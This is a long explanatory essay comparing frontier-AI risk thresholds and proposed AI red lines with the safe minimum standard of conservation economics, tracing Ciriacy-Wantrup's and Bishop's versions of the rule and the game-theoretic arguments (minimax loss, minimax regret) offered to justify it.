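# Intolerable-risk thresholds and AI red lines compared with the safe minimum standard and maxipok

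## Thresholds, red lines and the question of cost

An intolerable-risk threshold is the level of severe risk at which an AI developer says it will not build or release a model unless it first reduces the risk. An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that its opponents want governments to forbid without weighing the benefits case by case. Both limit a technology that may do great good and, in the view of many researchers, permanent harm. They raise a question that economists and philosophers have also faced elsewhere, which is how much society should give up to avoid a permanent loss when nobody knows how likely it is.

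Under the safe minimum standard (SMS), a rule from conservation economics, society should keep a resource out of the zone of irreversible loss unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* restates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok principle as the view that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

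### Frontier AI

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models at the cutting edge of the technology. Developers train foundation models on a very broad body of data so that people can use them for many different tasks. A model that was at the frontier two years ago probably no longer is.

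Few organisations build such models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The list is a fair guide to the field and includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

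The harms that most concern people who write thresholds are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. But AI also has benefits, and Baum (2014) calls the choice a "great downside dilemma" because people must either use the technology and risk a failure that civilisation may not survive, or forgo its benefits. He finds the same dilemma in the first nuclear weapon test and in proposals to cool the planet by geoengineering. Either choice has a cost, so anyone who sets a limit on AI has to decide how to treat that cost, even if they decide not to count it.

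### Four terms

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If one house in 300 burns each year and a fire costs the owner $300,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year, which an insurer can use to work out a premium. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, draws a safety rule from the same intuition: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In expected value terms, a harm a thousand times as large counts the same if it is a thousandth as likely.

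A loss is irreversible when no later effort can undo it: an owner can rebuild a burnt house, but nobody can restore a species after the last member has died and left no trace. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, shows what this does to the sums in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website. He writes social welfare as

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

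where E stands for the expected value, c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) the well-being that people get from it, and ρ the rate at which the calculation discounts the future. S_t is a switch. It equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers c_t for some years, and then c_t recovers. Extinction sets S_t to 0 for good, so that everything the integral would have added after that date disappears.

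AI development also involves irreversible steps that are much less severe than extinction. A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, as Raman and colleagues point out, but it cannot effectively take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The house fire is a case of risk because insurers have long records of fires, but no such record exists for human extinction, so estimates of its probability rest on opinion. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded. Between 41 and 51 per cent of them put it above 10 per cent. These figures are evidence of how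 seriously the field takes the matter, but they aren't frequencies, so insurers could not use them to price a policy.

Engineers have sometimes managed to turn uncertainty into something closer to risk. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American analysts broke a nuclear accident down into the failures of single components, gave each failure a probability and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method transfers poorly to AI because it requires a list of the ways the system may fail, and no such list is available for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. They describe two newer proposals, one that estimates harm scenario by scenario and one that maps the causes of harm in a network of conditional probabilities, and they find no consensus yet on the state of the art.

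Writers on AI policy use "risk" in its everyday sense, to mean any combination of likelihood and severity, so calling a risk "intolerable" does not imply that anyone has measured its likelihood.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if it is missing. Under American liability law, according to an article in the magazine Noema, a person injured by an AI system must prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Campaigners have tried to move the burden in both directions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) contrasts the Wingspread Statement of 1998 with the doctrine of "permissionless innovation". The statement's 32 signatories put the burden on the proponent of a hazardous activity, whereas permissionless innovation lets a new technology go ahead until a critic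 makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

The standard of proof is a separate question. Kaivanto quotes one version of the precautionary principle that would stop an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, this requires certainty, which is a higher standard than the one for a criminal conviction.

Burden of proof and uncertainty interact, and for AI the interaction may matter more than either alone. Tests on a new model are often inconclusive. The same results would then block its release if the developer had to show that the model is safe, but allow it if critics had to show that the model is dangerous.

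### Three ways to limit a dangerous activity

An authority managing a shrinking fish stock could weigh the expected catch against the expected damage each season and decide afresh. It could instead set a minimum stock level below which fishing stops, and lift the closure only if keeping it would cost the coastal towns more than they can reasonably bear. Or it could ban fishing of that stock altogether, whatever the cost to the towns.

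Cost-benefit analysis ordinarily involves weighing costs and benefits case by case, and it can still justify strong precautions against catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing disasters, including AI disasters, without any special concern for the far future. Leigh reports a model by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the baseline version, the figure is above 8 per cent.

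Yet the same method has led others to the opposite conclusion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties under international law, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, because regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how likely the catastrophe is, how much a given rule would reduce that likelihood, and how large the lost benefits would be. Under uncertainty, nobody knows these values.

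Kaivanto offers a more careful version of weighing, which compares the expected losses from blocking a harmless technology with those from allowing a harmful one. The regulator should show a red light when the expected loss from wrongly blocking is small relative to that from wrongly allowing, and a green light in the reverse case. Between the two is an amber range, where the best policy is to wait and monitor, perhaps by letting firms test their systems under supervision and on a small scale. The scheme has no fixed limit, though a very lopsided ratio of losses will produce something similar to one.

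A fixed limit with an exception for excessive cost differs from case-by-case weighing because the limit holds by default. Under such weighing, an activity may go ahead as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, even by a dollar. With a cost exception, a small surplus of benefit is not enough. The cost of keeping to the limit has to reach a much higher bar, and someone has to state that it has. The difficulty is deciding how high to set that bar. If it is low, the limit amounts to case-by-case weighing, and if no cost could ever reach it, the exception has no effect.

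Other mentions of cost are not always exceptions of this sort. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states shall not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis, and reads the phrase as requiring only that a state choose the cheapest means to an end it has already accepted. Kaivanto considers that reading too, but prefers to take "cost-effective" to mean that a measure's benefits must exceed its costs, in which case cost can rule out protection altogether.

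Outright prohibition does not take cost into account. Jackson and colleagues say that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the claim that some risks are categorically intolerable, so states must prohibit them rather than merely manage them. Decision theorists can state this claim precisely. Let A be a world with all the benefits of a technology, B a world without the technology, and C a catastrophe. The axiom of continuity implies that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would consider some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B, and would accept the gamble for the benefits if the chance of C were small enough. Someone for whom avoiding C is what Kaivanto calls a protected value would reject every such gamble, however small the chance of C.

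Applied literally, that attitude would rule out almost everything, since few activities have a zero probability of contributing to disaster. Workable prohibitions avoid this problem by banning specific conduct instead of setting a probability limit. A state that has renounced biological weapons may not stockpile them, and it does not have to calculate the chance that a given stockpile would cause an epidemic.

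A single document can combine a fixed limit with ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" threshold and the developer cannot mitigate the risk. Below that threshold, the developer will consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models. The passage mentions no exception to the limit for cost.

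### The limits on AI, and where they come from

Three kinds of limit on frontier AI have been adopted or proposed. First, developers set thresholds for themselves in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and many of them had promised at Seoul to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. Second, legislators have banned certain uses of AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act, and some laws and bills let a public authority stop a model. Third, there are appeals for international prohibitions, above all the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025 to press governments for an agreement by the end of 2026.

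An AI threshold or red line has the structure of the safe minimum standard if it keeps an activity away from irreversible loss before anyone has proved that the loss would follow, applies by default, and can be set aside only when keeping it would be unacceptably costly to society. Some AI limits may turn out to be case-by-case weighing of costs and benefits, described in stricter language. Others may be absolute prohibitions, or may be set aside for reasons that have little to do with social cost, such as a rival's decision to go ahead. To classify a limit, we need to know what triggers it, who must prove what, who decides, and which costs or circumstances can override it.

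AI thresholds and red lines may resemble the SMS in structure, but they were not derived from it. The term "safe minimum standard" does not appear in the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments or in the Global Call, and no known AI policy document or commentary uses it. Jackson and colleagues instead trace thresholds and red lines to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, and they see the rules for life-science research that could enable mass harm as the most technically mature precedent. Raman and colleagues look to aviation, health care, nuclear energy and chemical manufacturing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites work on the industrial-safety principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle does take cost into account, but it comes from engineering practice rather than conservation economics.

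Even Leigh, an economist lecturing on irreversible loss under uncertainty, which is the very problem the SMS addresses, does not mention it.

The closest thing to a historical link between these AI proposals and the SMS is environmental law. The organisers of the *Global Call* count the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the High Seas Treaty among their precedents, and some lawyers base arguments for AI regulation on the Rio Declaration, which shares the SMS's concern with irreversible damage. The SMS may therefore have had some indirect influence, but the link is too weak to support any inference about cost. If an AI threshold or red line doesn't specify what happens when keeping it becomes very expensive, this history gives readers no grounds to assume that the economists' exception applies.

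## How the safe minimum standard works

S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the safe minimum standard in his book *Resource Conservation* (1952). Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, considers it perhaps his most enduring concept. Ciriacy-Wantrup explained some of the thinking behind the standard to Californian farmers in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951), while the book was still in press.

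The amount of timber, range grass or wildlife that people take in one period affects how much will grow in the next. This is not true of metal ore, which does not renew itself, or of sunlight, which keeps arriving whatever anyone does. A rancher who has overgrazed a range can often reseed it. But some renewable resources have what Ciriacy-Wantrup called a "danger zone". Once their flow has fallen below it, people can restore them only at great cost or not at all. His example was the passenger pigeon, which nobody could bring back after the breeding stock was gone.

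### From the critical zone to the standard

In the book, the danger zone became the "critical zone". If a fishery's stock falls from 100,000 tonnes to 60,000, a few years of lighter fishing will rebuild it. The critical zone is the range between 40,000 and 20,000 tonnes, where rebuilding becomes uneconomic or impossible at some unknown point. The safe minimum standard keeps the stock out of the whole range, so the authority halts the decline at 40,000 tonnes or above, even though the true threshold may be 25,000.

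Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, complain that several later writers missed this point and treated the threshold as a number that experts can calculate and users may approach. An authority that did so would take its best estimate, say 30,000 tonnes, and let boats fish the stock down to it. Ordinary optimising tends to do the same. In a formal model by the economists Perrings and Pearce, which Seidl and Tisdell report, maximising net benefit brings activity very close to the point where the damage suddenly jumps, which is dangerous if nobody knows exactly where that point is.

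Ciriacy-Wantrup considered a loss irreversible when reversing it would be uneconomic, even if it was still biologically possible. He held that irreversibility depends on technology, wants and social institutions, which fits his view of resources in general. He told the farmers that uranium ore became a resource only when people had learned how to use it. If a resource exists only in relation to people's needs and knowledge, then whether it is lost for good must depend on them too.

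The economic definition makes the standard stricter than a biological one, since the economic threshold is reached first. It also means the threshold can move, for example if someone finds a cheaper way to breed fish in captivity. Biologists can't determine the threshold alone, because judging what is too expensive to restore involves values as well as facts.

Besides the threshold, the value of what would be lost is also uncertain. Richard Bishop, an economist who later revised the rule, gives several examples in *The Economics of Endangered Species* (1977). Some American states had paid bounties for horseshoe crabs, which people regarded as a pest, before medical researchers became interested in using them to detect bacterial toxins. Bishop also cites an estimate that there were 10 million species and subspecies on earth, 8.5 million of them still undiscovered. Nobody can calculate the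 expected benefit of saving a species with so much unknown, so Ciriacy-Wantrup did not make the standard depend on such a calculation.

A tonnage illustrates the idea well, but he thought single quantities were generally impractical as standards. The physical conditions that mark a critical zone vary greatly between resources, and scientists would have to study each animal population separately to find the smallest number that could survive. He preferred to specify practices that keep users away from the zone, or conditions that they must maintain. In a 1961 paper on water quality, for instance, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen in the water for fish to stay healthy. This avoided the hardest part of a cost-benefit analysis, pricing the benefits of clean water.

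The way people use a resource can also matter more than the amount they take. Ciriacy-Wantrup warned farmers that ploughing up and down a hill may harm the soil's productivity more than removing nutrients with the harvest does. Practices may also be easier to police than quantities. Seidl and Tisdell cite research on traditional communities, which tend to control how, when and where people fish or graze animals rather than how much each member takes.

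After a society has set the standard, economists still have to find the cheapest way to meet it. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted it achieved "with minimum total social costs". The fishery authority might compare shorter seasons, wider net meshes and a tax on landings, and choose whichever keeps the stock above 40,000 tonnes at the lowest cost. It would not reconsider whether to keep the 40,000-tonne minimum. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, think the word "standard" has misled economists, who associate it with regulations that prescribe a particular technology. They suggest that "safe minimum state" would have been a better name, because the rule sets a target and leaves the means open.

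### Small costs and Bishop's proviso

Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that the standard "should actually be realized under all conditions", in a passage that Seidl and Tisdell quote, and he expected the cost to be small. Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, sets out three senses in which Ciriacy-Wantrup meant this. The cost is small in absolute terms if people act in time and choose the right tools. It is also small compared with the losses the standard may prevent, and with what a country already spends on defence and public health to protect its own continuity.

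These claims apply only where human activity causes the decline. If a species is dying out naturally, saving it might be cheap or very expensive. The cost also depends on timing. A county can steer new housing away from a nesting area at little cost before anyone has built there, but buying out and demolishing a finished suburb would be far more expensive.

Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the costs of meeting the standard are still small. In the 1950s most conservation problems were local, and Ciriacy-Wantrup could assume that most uses of resources already met the standard. Depletion has since become global, which may have made the standard much more expensive to meet. If they are right, the most important problem for anyone who wants to use the rule is what to do when the cost is high, which Ciriacy-Wantrup could largely set aside.

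In *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), Bishop argued that society should avoid extinction unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. In the 1977 paper, he had found the minimax reasoning behind the rule too conservative. Ready and Bishop later concluded, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, that game theory could not justify the rule at all. Bishop preferred to compare the decision with buying insurance. A homeowner will usually buy fire insurance that seems cheap, but may well accept the risk if the premium is unacceptably high.

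Most later writers have adopted Bishop's version, though economists disagree about whether it is faithful to the original. Bishop and Scott think Ciriacy-Wantrup would have allowed exceptions, because he called the standard "an objective of conservation policy" and other objectives could presumably take precedence over it. Seidl and Tisdell count the proviso among the "mutations" of his idea.

The evidence is mixed. "Under all conditions" is hard to reconcile with any exception, and the word "objective" is weak evidence for one. But Bishop credits the insurance comparison to Ciriacy-Wantrup's later work, and that comparison leaves room for an exception because people can decline to buy insurance. Ciriacy-Wantrup also commented on a draft of Bishop's 1977 paper, although this doesn't show that he agreed with the proviso. Perhaps he saw no need for an exception because he did not expect the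 standard to become expensive.

Seidl and Tisdell are more critical of how other economists interpreted the proviso. Some concluded that cost-benefit analysis could determine when a cost is unacceptable, which reduces the SMS to a way to identify cases that deserve a closer look. Bishop, however, thought that deciding which costs are unacceptably large went beyond economics, and he described it as a matter of distribution between generations.

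Bishop and Scott develop this into what they call a "soft constraint". The economist assumes, for the analysis, that society will protect the species, and then works out how much people alive now would have to give up. This is the cost of sparing future generations the uncertainty that extinction would impose. Economists have no accepted way of trading fairness against efficiency, so they can estimate the cost but cannot say whether society should pay it. According to Bishop and Scott, most advocates of the SMS want to go further and use the standard to guide the decision itself, because they think the uncertainty is too deep for probability calculations.

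### The price of saving the condor

Bishop's work on the California condor shows how an economist might arrive at such a price. About 60 condors were known to survive in 1972. Their main nesting area, in the Los Padres National Forest in Ventura County, also looked promising for oil and gas. Bishop believed drilling there would almost certainly wipe out the species.

Protecting the condor requires direct spending on research, management and perhaps artificial feeding. Society also forgoes the benefits of developing the habitat's oil, phosphate, water and other resources, a cost that Bishop expected to be far larger.

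Bishop entered under that second heading the extra cost of getting the same supply of oil from somewhere else, rather than the oil's full market value. If producing a given quantity inside the habitat costs $Y, and producing it elsewhere and bringing it to the same market costs $Z, then staying out of the habitat costs Z − Y. If the figures are $8 and $10 a barrel, protecting the condor costs $2 a barrel, because people still get their oil. The method works if output from the habitat is too small to affect the market price, which Bishop thought likely. It also requires the analyst to count any environmental damage at the alternative site.

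Limits on drilling and building protect scenery, watersheds and outdoor recreation as well as the condor. In Bishop's view, charging their whole cost to the condor would be as wrong as charging the whole cost of a multipurpose water project to irrigation. He would count only the cost of changes in land-use policy that saving the condor makes necessary.

The 1972 paper contained no results, but five years later Bishop put the forgone benefits at about $3 million a year, most of it from oil. This was probably an overestimate. Oil left in the ground can be used later, so society loses only by the delay, and Bishop had assumed its price would stay at around $10 a barrel. If the price rose, the unused oil would gain value and waiting would cost less. He had also not subtracted the measurable benefits of protection, such as recreation. He saw no need to, since even $3 million was perhaps 1 per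 cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

The comparison with chewing gum helps a reader judge whether the country can afford to save the condor, but it doesn't show how the cost falls on particular people, such as a landowner in Ventura County. It also covers only one species. A commentator on Bishop's earlier work had already asked about the total cost of saving many. At $3 million each, the 188 species and subspecies of American mammals, birds and reptiles that the federal government then listed as threatened would have cost $564 million a year, nearly twice the national spending on chewing gum. Bishop replied that the condor was unusually expensive because it happened to nest on potential oil land, and that most other species should cost much less. That is plausible, but he acknowledged that the single-species method left important issues for future research.

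The case also complicates the premise about acting early. By 1977 only about 50 condors remained, the population showed no sign of responding sufficiently to protection, and Bishop thought it might already have crossed its critical zone. Yet his estimate of the annual cost was still low. Acting late seems to have reduced the chance of success more than it raised the cost.

Bishop saw the same principles in the economist Allen Kneese's writing on nuclear power. Releasing large amounts of long-lived radioactive material into the environment is rather like an irreversible loss, and Kneese argued that conventional cost-benefit analysis was unsuitable for it. The alternative was to generate electricity from coal, and he did not think the extra cost was large enough to justify the risks of widespread nuclear power. The reasoning can therefore extend from natural resources to a technology, but the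 result depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. Bishop's instruction was to include environmental damage from the alternative, so anyone who followed it today would also have to count the climate warming caused by burning coal.

### Who decides that a cost is unacceptable

Bishop left the decision to society, acting through its established institutions. According to Bishop and Scott, the economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer proposed a more demanding rule in 1995, under which society must complete an "extraordinary decision process", a serious and searching procedure, before it relaxes the standard. Randall and Farmer objected to routine trade-offs in which giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a net gain. Their process may still end with a decision to let a species go extinct.

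The proposal leaves much open, and Bishop and Scott can only presume that the process involves deciding how far to enforce the standard when it conflicts with other goals. One working example is the American Endangered Species Act, which lets a special committee grant exemptions. Farmer and Randall later explored discussion within the affected communities as a way to set the standard. Seidl and Tisdell find this promising but doubt that it will be easy. People disagree about the facts and about how much risk to bear, some of the losers never count as legitimate stakeholders, and in practice someone often imposes the final choice on those who still object.

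This procedure is too demanding to use for every small decision about land or water, so decisions have to be sorted first. The philosopher Bryan Norton and the economist Michael Toman proposed a two-tier model for this. Markets and ordinary public policy handle choices whose effects are modest or short-lived, while choices with potentially large and irreversible effects go to a separate public debate about whether to apply the SMS. Bishop and Scott call that debate the second tier and Seidl and Tisdell call it the first, but both pairs keep the SMS apart from everyday trade-offs. They differ on how firm the separation is, with Seidl and Tisdell stressing that everyday activities may not overrule the framework and Bishop and Scott stressing that the debate could still go against the SMS.

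*Integrating The Environment And The Economy* (1995), a volume of workshop papers from the US Environmental Protection Agency, reprints an article in which Toman drew the safe minimum standard as a square diagram. One axis shows how much damage an environmental impact would do, and the other shows how irreversible it would be. Where the damage is small and reversible, cost-benefit analysis is good enough. As damage and irreversibility increase, limits that society has agreed in advance increasingly replace it.

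The boundary in the diagram is deliberately fuzzy, and people will put it in different places. Toman expected that ecologists would restrict irreversible impacts even if their cost was fairly low, while economists who are confident of finding substitutes would worry mainly about high-cost impacts. Some economists might see no need for a boundary. Society can still change a limit if keeping it seems too costly, but Toman would put a higher burden of proof on anyone who argues for accepting a costly and irreversible impact.

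Seidl and Tisdell also put a burden on whoever may harm the environment, but they require that party to prove that the activity is ecologically harmless. The two burdens are compatible. If an oil company can show that drilling will not harm the condor, the standard gives no reason to stop it. If it cannot, it might still show that staying out would cost society an intolerable amount. Under the SMS, the burden of proof on both points falls on the company, and if the evidence is inconclusive on both, it stays out.

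The economist Ulrich Hampicke asked to whom the cost in Bishop's proviso must be intolerable, a question Seidl and Tisdell consider central. Writing about conservation conflicts in developing countries, he argued that a fairer distribution of wealth would often remove the doubt about whether the cost was acceptable. In his view, what looks like a sacrifice by the present generation for future ones is really a need for redistribution among people alive now. So before a government makes an exception to a limit that would ruin a fishing village, it should ask whether the rest of the country could compensate the village instead.

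National averages can also hide serious harm. Bishop and Scott point out that AIDS must have had only a small effect on national income in the United States and Europe, yet both devoted substantial resources to it because it so severely harmed the people it affected. They are discussing the losses from extinction, but the point applies equally to the cost of preventing it, since a district may be crushed by a cost that is trivial for the country as a whole.

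People not yet born cannot take part in any decision process, however extraordinary. Bishop and Scott turn to American trust law for guidance on how to act for them. It requires a trustee to take more care with other people's property than a business person would take in trade or speculation. A trustee's main duty is to preserve the capital, even at the expense of growth. If people alive now hold the earth's species in trust, they should accept a higher cost to avoid extinction than they would if only their own interests were at stake, though the analogy does not establish how much higher.

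### Five questions for any limit

A limit on another activity, such as AI development, has the structure of the safe minimum standard to the extent that five questions about the limit have the right answers.

1. Is the feared loss irreversible past an uncertain line? Economic irreversibility is enough, but a large loss that people could afford to make good later does not qualify.
2. Does the limit lie short of that line? There has to be a margin for error about where the line is.
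3. Is staying inside the limit the default, without case-by-case weighing? A small net benefit from crossing it must not be sufficient.
4. Who bears the burden of proof? Under the SMS it is the party that wants to cross the limit or relax it.
5. Is an intolerable social cost the only exception, and does a special procedure decide whether the cost is that high? A cost to one firm or one district counts as part of the social cost, but is not automatically intolerable for society.

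The fifth question is the hardest to satisfy, even for the economists who developed the rule. Ciriacy-Wantrup's version fails if "under all conditions" is meant literally, because it then allows no exception. Bishop's version allows an exception but relies on ordinary public institutions to apply it. The rule passes in full only with Randall and Farmer's extraordinary decision process.

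## When caution is rational without known probabilities

Under the safe minimum standard, a fishery authority halts the stock's decline at 40,000 tonnes even though nobody can say how likely a collapse would be at 35,000. Economists cannot justify this with expected values, because they have no probabilities to multiply the losses by. Ciriacy-Wantrup looked for a justification in game theory, then a new field. He compared conservation to a game of "man playing against nature", and called his standard a relative of what economists now call minimax loss, or maximin. Someone following that rule chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest.

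The rule requires only a list of the possible outcomes and their sizes, not their probabilities. Bishop and Scott call this state of knowledge pure uncertainty. Bishop formalized the argument in 1978, but in 1991 he and Richard Ready found that applying the same rule could also lead to choosing extinction.

### Two games with opposite answers

In the games that Ready and Bishop analysed, society chooses between preserving a species and carrying out a project that would wipe it out. The species may supply the cure for a disease. Suppose, for illustration, that the project is worth 10 and the disease would cause a loss of 100.

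In the insurance game, everyone knows that the species holds the cure, but nobody knows whether the disease will break out. If society preserves the species, it can cure any outbreak, so it loses only the project's benefit of 10. If it develops the site, it loses 100 if the disease breaks out and nothing otherwise. The worst possible loss is 10 under preservation and 100 under development, so minimax loss favours preservation.

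In the lottery game, the disease is certain to come, but whether the species would provide a cure is uncertain. Development leads to a loss of 100 whether or not the species would have provided one. Preservation leads to a loss of 10 if the cure works but 110 if it fails, because society then suffers the disease as well as giving up the project. The worst possible loss is 110 under preservation and 100 under development, so minimax loss favours development.

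Rogers and Sinden (1993), in *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*, set out both games in symbols and measure losses from a different baseline, an undeveloped site. With the numbers used here, their method subtracts 10 from every loss in the insurance game and 110 from every loss in the lottery game, which leaves the order of the options unchanged.

Rogers and Sinden also applied the insurance game to a real dispute over 561 hectares of old-growth forest in New South Wales. The forest sheltered 18 threatened and rare species, and leaving it unlogged would immediately reduce local sawmills' profits by $900,000 and eliminate four jobs. In the insurance game, the answer depends on whether losing the species would be worse than losing the money and the jobs. They therefore surveyed residents of two nearby towns about such trade-offs, and a majority were willing to give up some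 regional income to save endangered species. The lottery game would not have required a survey. In that game, minimax loss recommends logging however valuable the species might be, because preservation always risks giving up the money and jobs for no benefit.

A planner will often be unsure both whether the disease will come and whether the cure will work. In the worst case, the disease comes and the cure fails, and the loss is 110 with preservation and 100 with development. Minimax loss therefore leads to extinction in this more realistic game too.

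### Regret instead of loss

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, attributes the problem to the decision rule and proposes minimax regret instead. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. A planner finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option with the smallest one.

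In the insurance game, if an outbreak occurs, development leads to a loss of 100 when preservation would have led to a loss of 10, so the regret from development is 90. If there is no outbreak, preservation has a regret of 10, the value of the project. In the lottery game, development has a regret of 90 if the cure would have worked, and preservation has a regret of 10 if the cure fails. Preservation therefore has the smaller maximum regret in both games, 10 compared with 90 for development.

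| Game and choice | Loss if the species proves useful | Loss if it does not | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: preserve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Insurance: develop | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Lottery: preserve | 10 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Lottery: develop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The table also shows what went wrong with minimax loss. The lottery game is the insurance game with 100 added to both losses in the column where the species proves useless. Society suffers that extra 100 whichever option it picks, so it seems irrelevant to the choice. The mathematician John Milnor made this an axiom, called bonus invariance, under which adding the same amount to every option's result in one state of the world should not change their ranking. Palmini points out that minimax loss violates the axiom. Minimax regret satisfies it because a loss common to both options cancels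 out when one option's loss is subtracted from the other's.

Minimax regret also favours preservation only up to a certain cost. If the project were worth 60 instead of 10, the largest regret would be 60 for preservation and 40 for development, so the rule would favour development. In these games the switch comes at 50, half the cost of the disease. Palmini accepts that under this rule the standard depends on the size of the benefits forgone and is not absolute. He also finds that the rule moves the burden of argument from preservationists to developers, as Seidl and Tisdell say the SMS requires.

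This is probably the best argument that game theory offers for the SMS, but the rule has the awkward property that adding an option nobody should choose can reverse its ranking of the others. Suppose a company proposes a third option, a huge mine on the same site, worth 95 if there is no disease but sure to double the cost of any outbreak to 200. The mine's largest regret is 105, so the rule rejects it. But adding the mine raises the regret of the other options in a world without disease, to 95 for preservation and 85 for the original project. The project's largest regret is still 90, so it now beats preservation.

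Seidl and Tisdell have more practical doubts. People can still disagree about which game describes their problem and which rule to use, and minimax regret depends on estimates of costs and benefits that are as uncertain as before. Seidl and Tisdell conclude that game theory cannot settle whether to develop or protect a resource, and that erring on the safe side, as Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted, has to rest on a deliberate social decision.

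### Is it rational to plan for the worst?

A more obvious fault of minimax loss is its extreme pessimism. In the insurance game, society would give up a project worth 99 to avoid a possible loss of 100, even if the chance of an outbreak were one in a billion. As Bishop and Scott put it, the rule would preserve a species even if doing so cost only one dollar less than the worst conceivable loss from its extinction. Game theorists devised minimax for a contest with an opponent who gains whatever the player loses, but nature is not such an opponent. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, say that a planner who uses the rule in effect treats the worst outcome as certain.

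Minimax regret is less extreme, since it supports paying only up to 50, but like minimax loss it takes no account of how likely the outbreak is.

One reply comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who asked in 1972 how a rational person would choose with no information that singled out any state of the world. They proved that anyone who accepts their four axioms will look only at each option's best and worst outcomes. Maximin fits this description, so Bishop and Scott argue that it can't be dismissed as irrationally conservative. But the axioms also allow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Someone following it in the insurance game would choose development.

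The result also does not support Palmini's rule, because a planner who uses minimax regret has to compare the options state by state, which takes more information than the best and worst outcome of each. So a defender of the SMS can appeal to Arrow and Hurwicz or to Palmini, but not to both.

Another reply is that the critics' own method is no more rational. Anyone who insists on calculating expected values without evidence of the probabilities must assume them, and one traditional way to do so is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every possibility an equal chance. Bishop and Scott test this principle with the example of a dam that would cool a river. A fish downstream cannot spawn if the water falls below a certain temperature. Nobody can predict whether the water will get that cold, or whether shifting sediment will create a warmer place to spawn.

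If analysts treat every outcome they list as equally likely, their decision can depend on how they divide up the outcomes. Suppose the dam is worth 40 and losing the fish would be a loss of 100. An analyst who lists only extinction and survival gives extinction a probability of one half, expects a loss of 50, and rejects the dam. Another analyst splits survival into two outcomes, survival because the water stays warm enough and survival because of the new habitat. This analyst gives extinction a probability of one third, expects a loss of about 33, and builds the dam.

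The economists Richard Woodward and Richard Bishop concluded in 1997, in a passage that Bishop and Scott quote, that decisions can be rational without probabilities and that it may be irrational to invent them. The dam example only partly supports the second point. It discredits assigning equal probabilities, but a biologist who has studied similar rivers might have some reason to say that extinction is unlikely, and a rule that ignores her opinion discards information.

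Some decision theorists have tried to keep that information without treating it as exact. If someone can say only that a probability lies between 40 and 60 per cent, models by Itzhak Gilboa, David Schmeidler and others let them use the whole range. A planner calculates each option's expected loss using the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then picks the option with the smallest loss. Heal and Millner (2017) discuss applying such models to climate change and biodiversity loss. They argue that the uncertainty in both cases is so extensive that expected utility theory may not capture important aspects of people's preferences.

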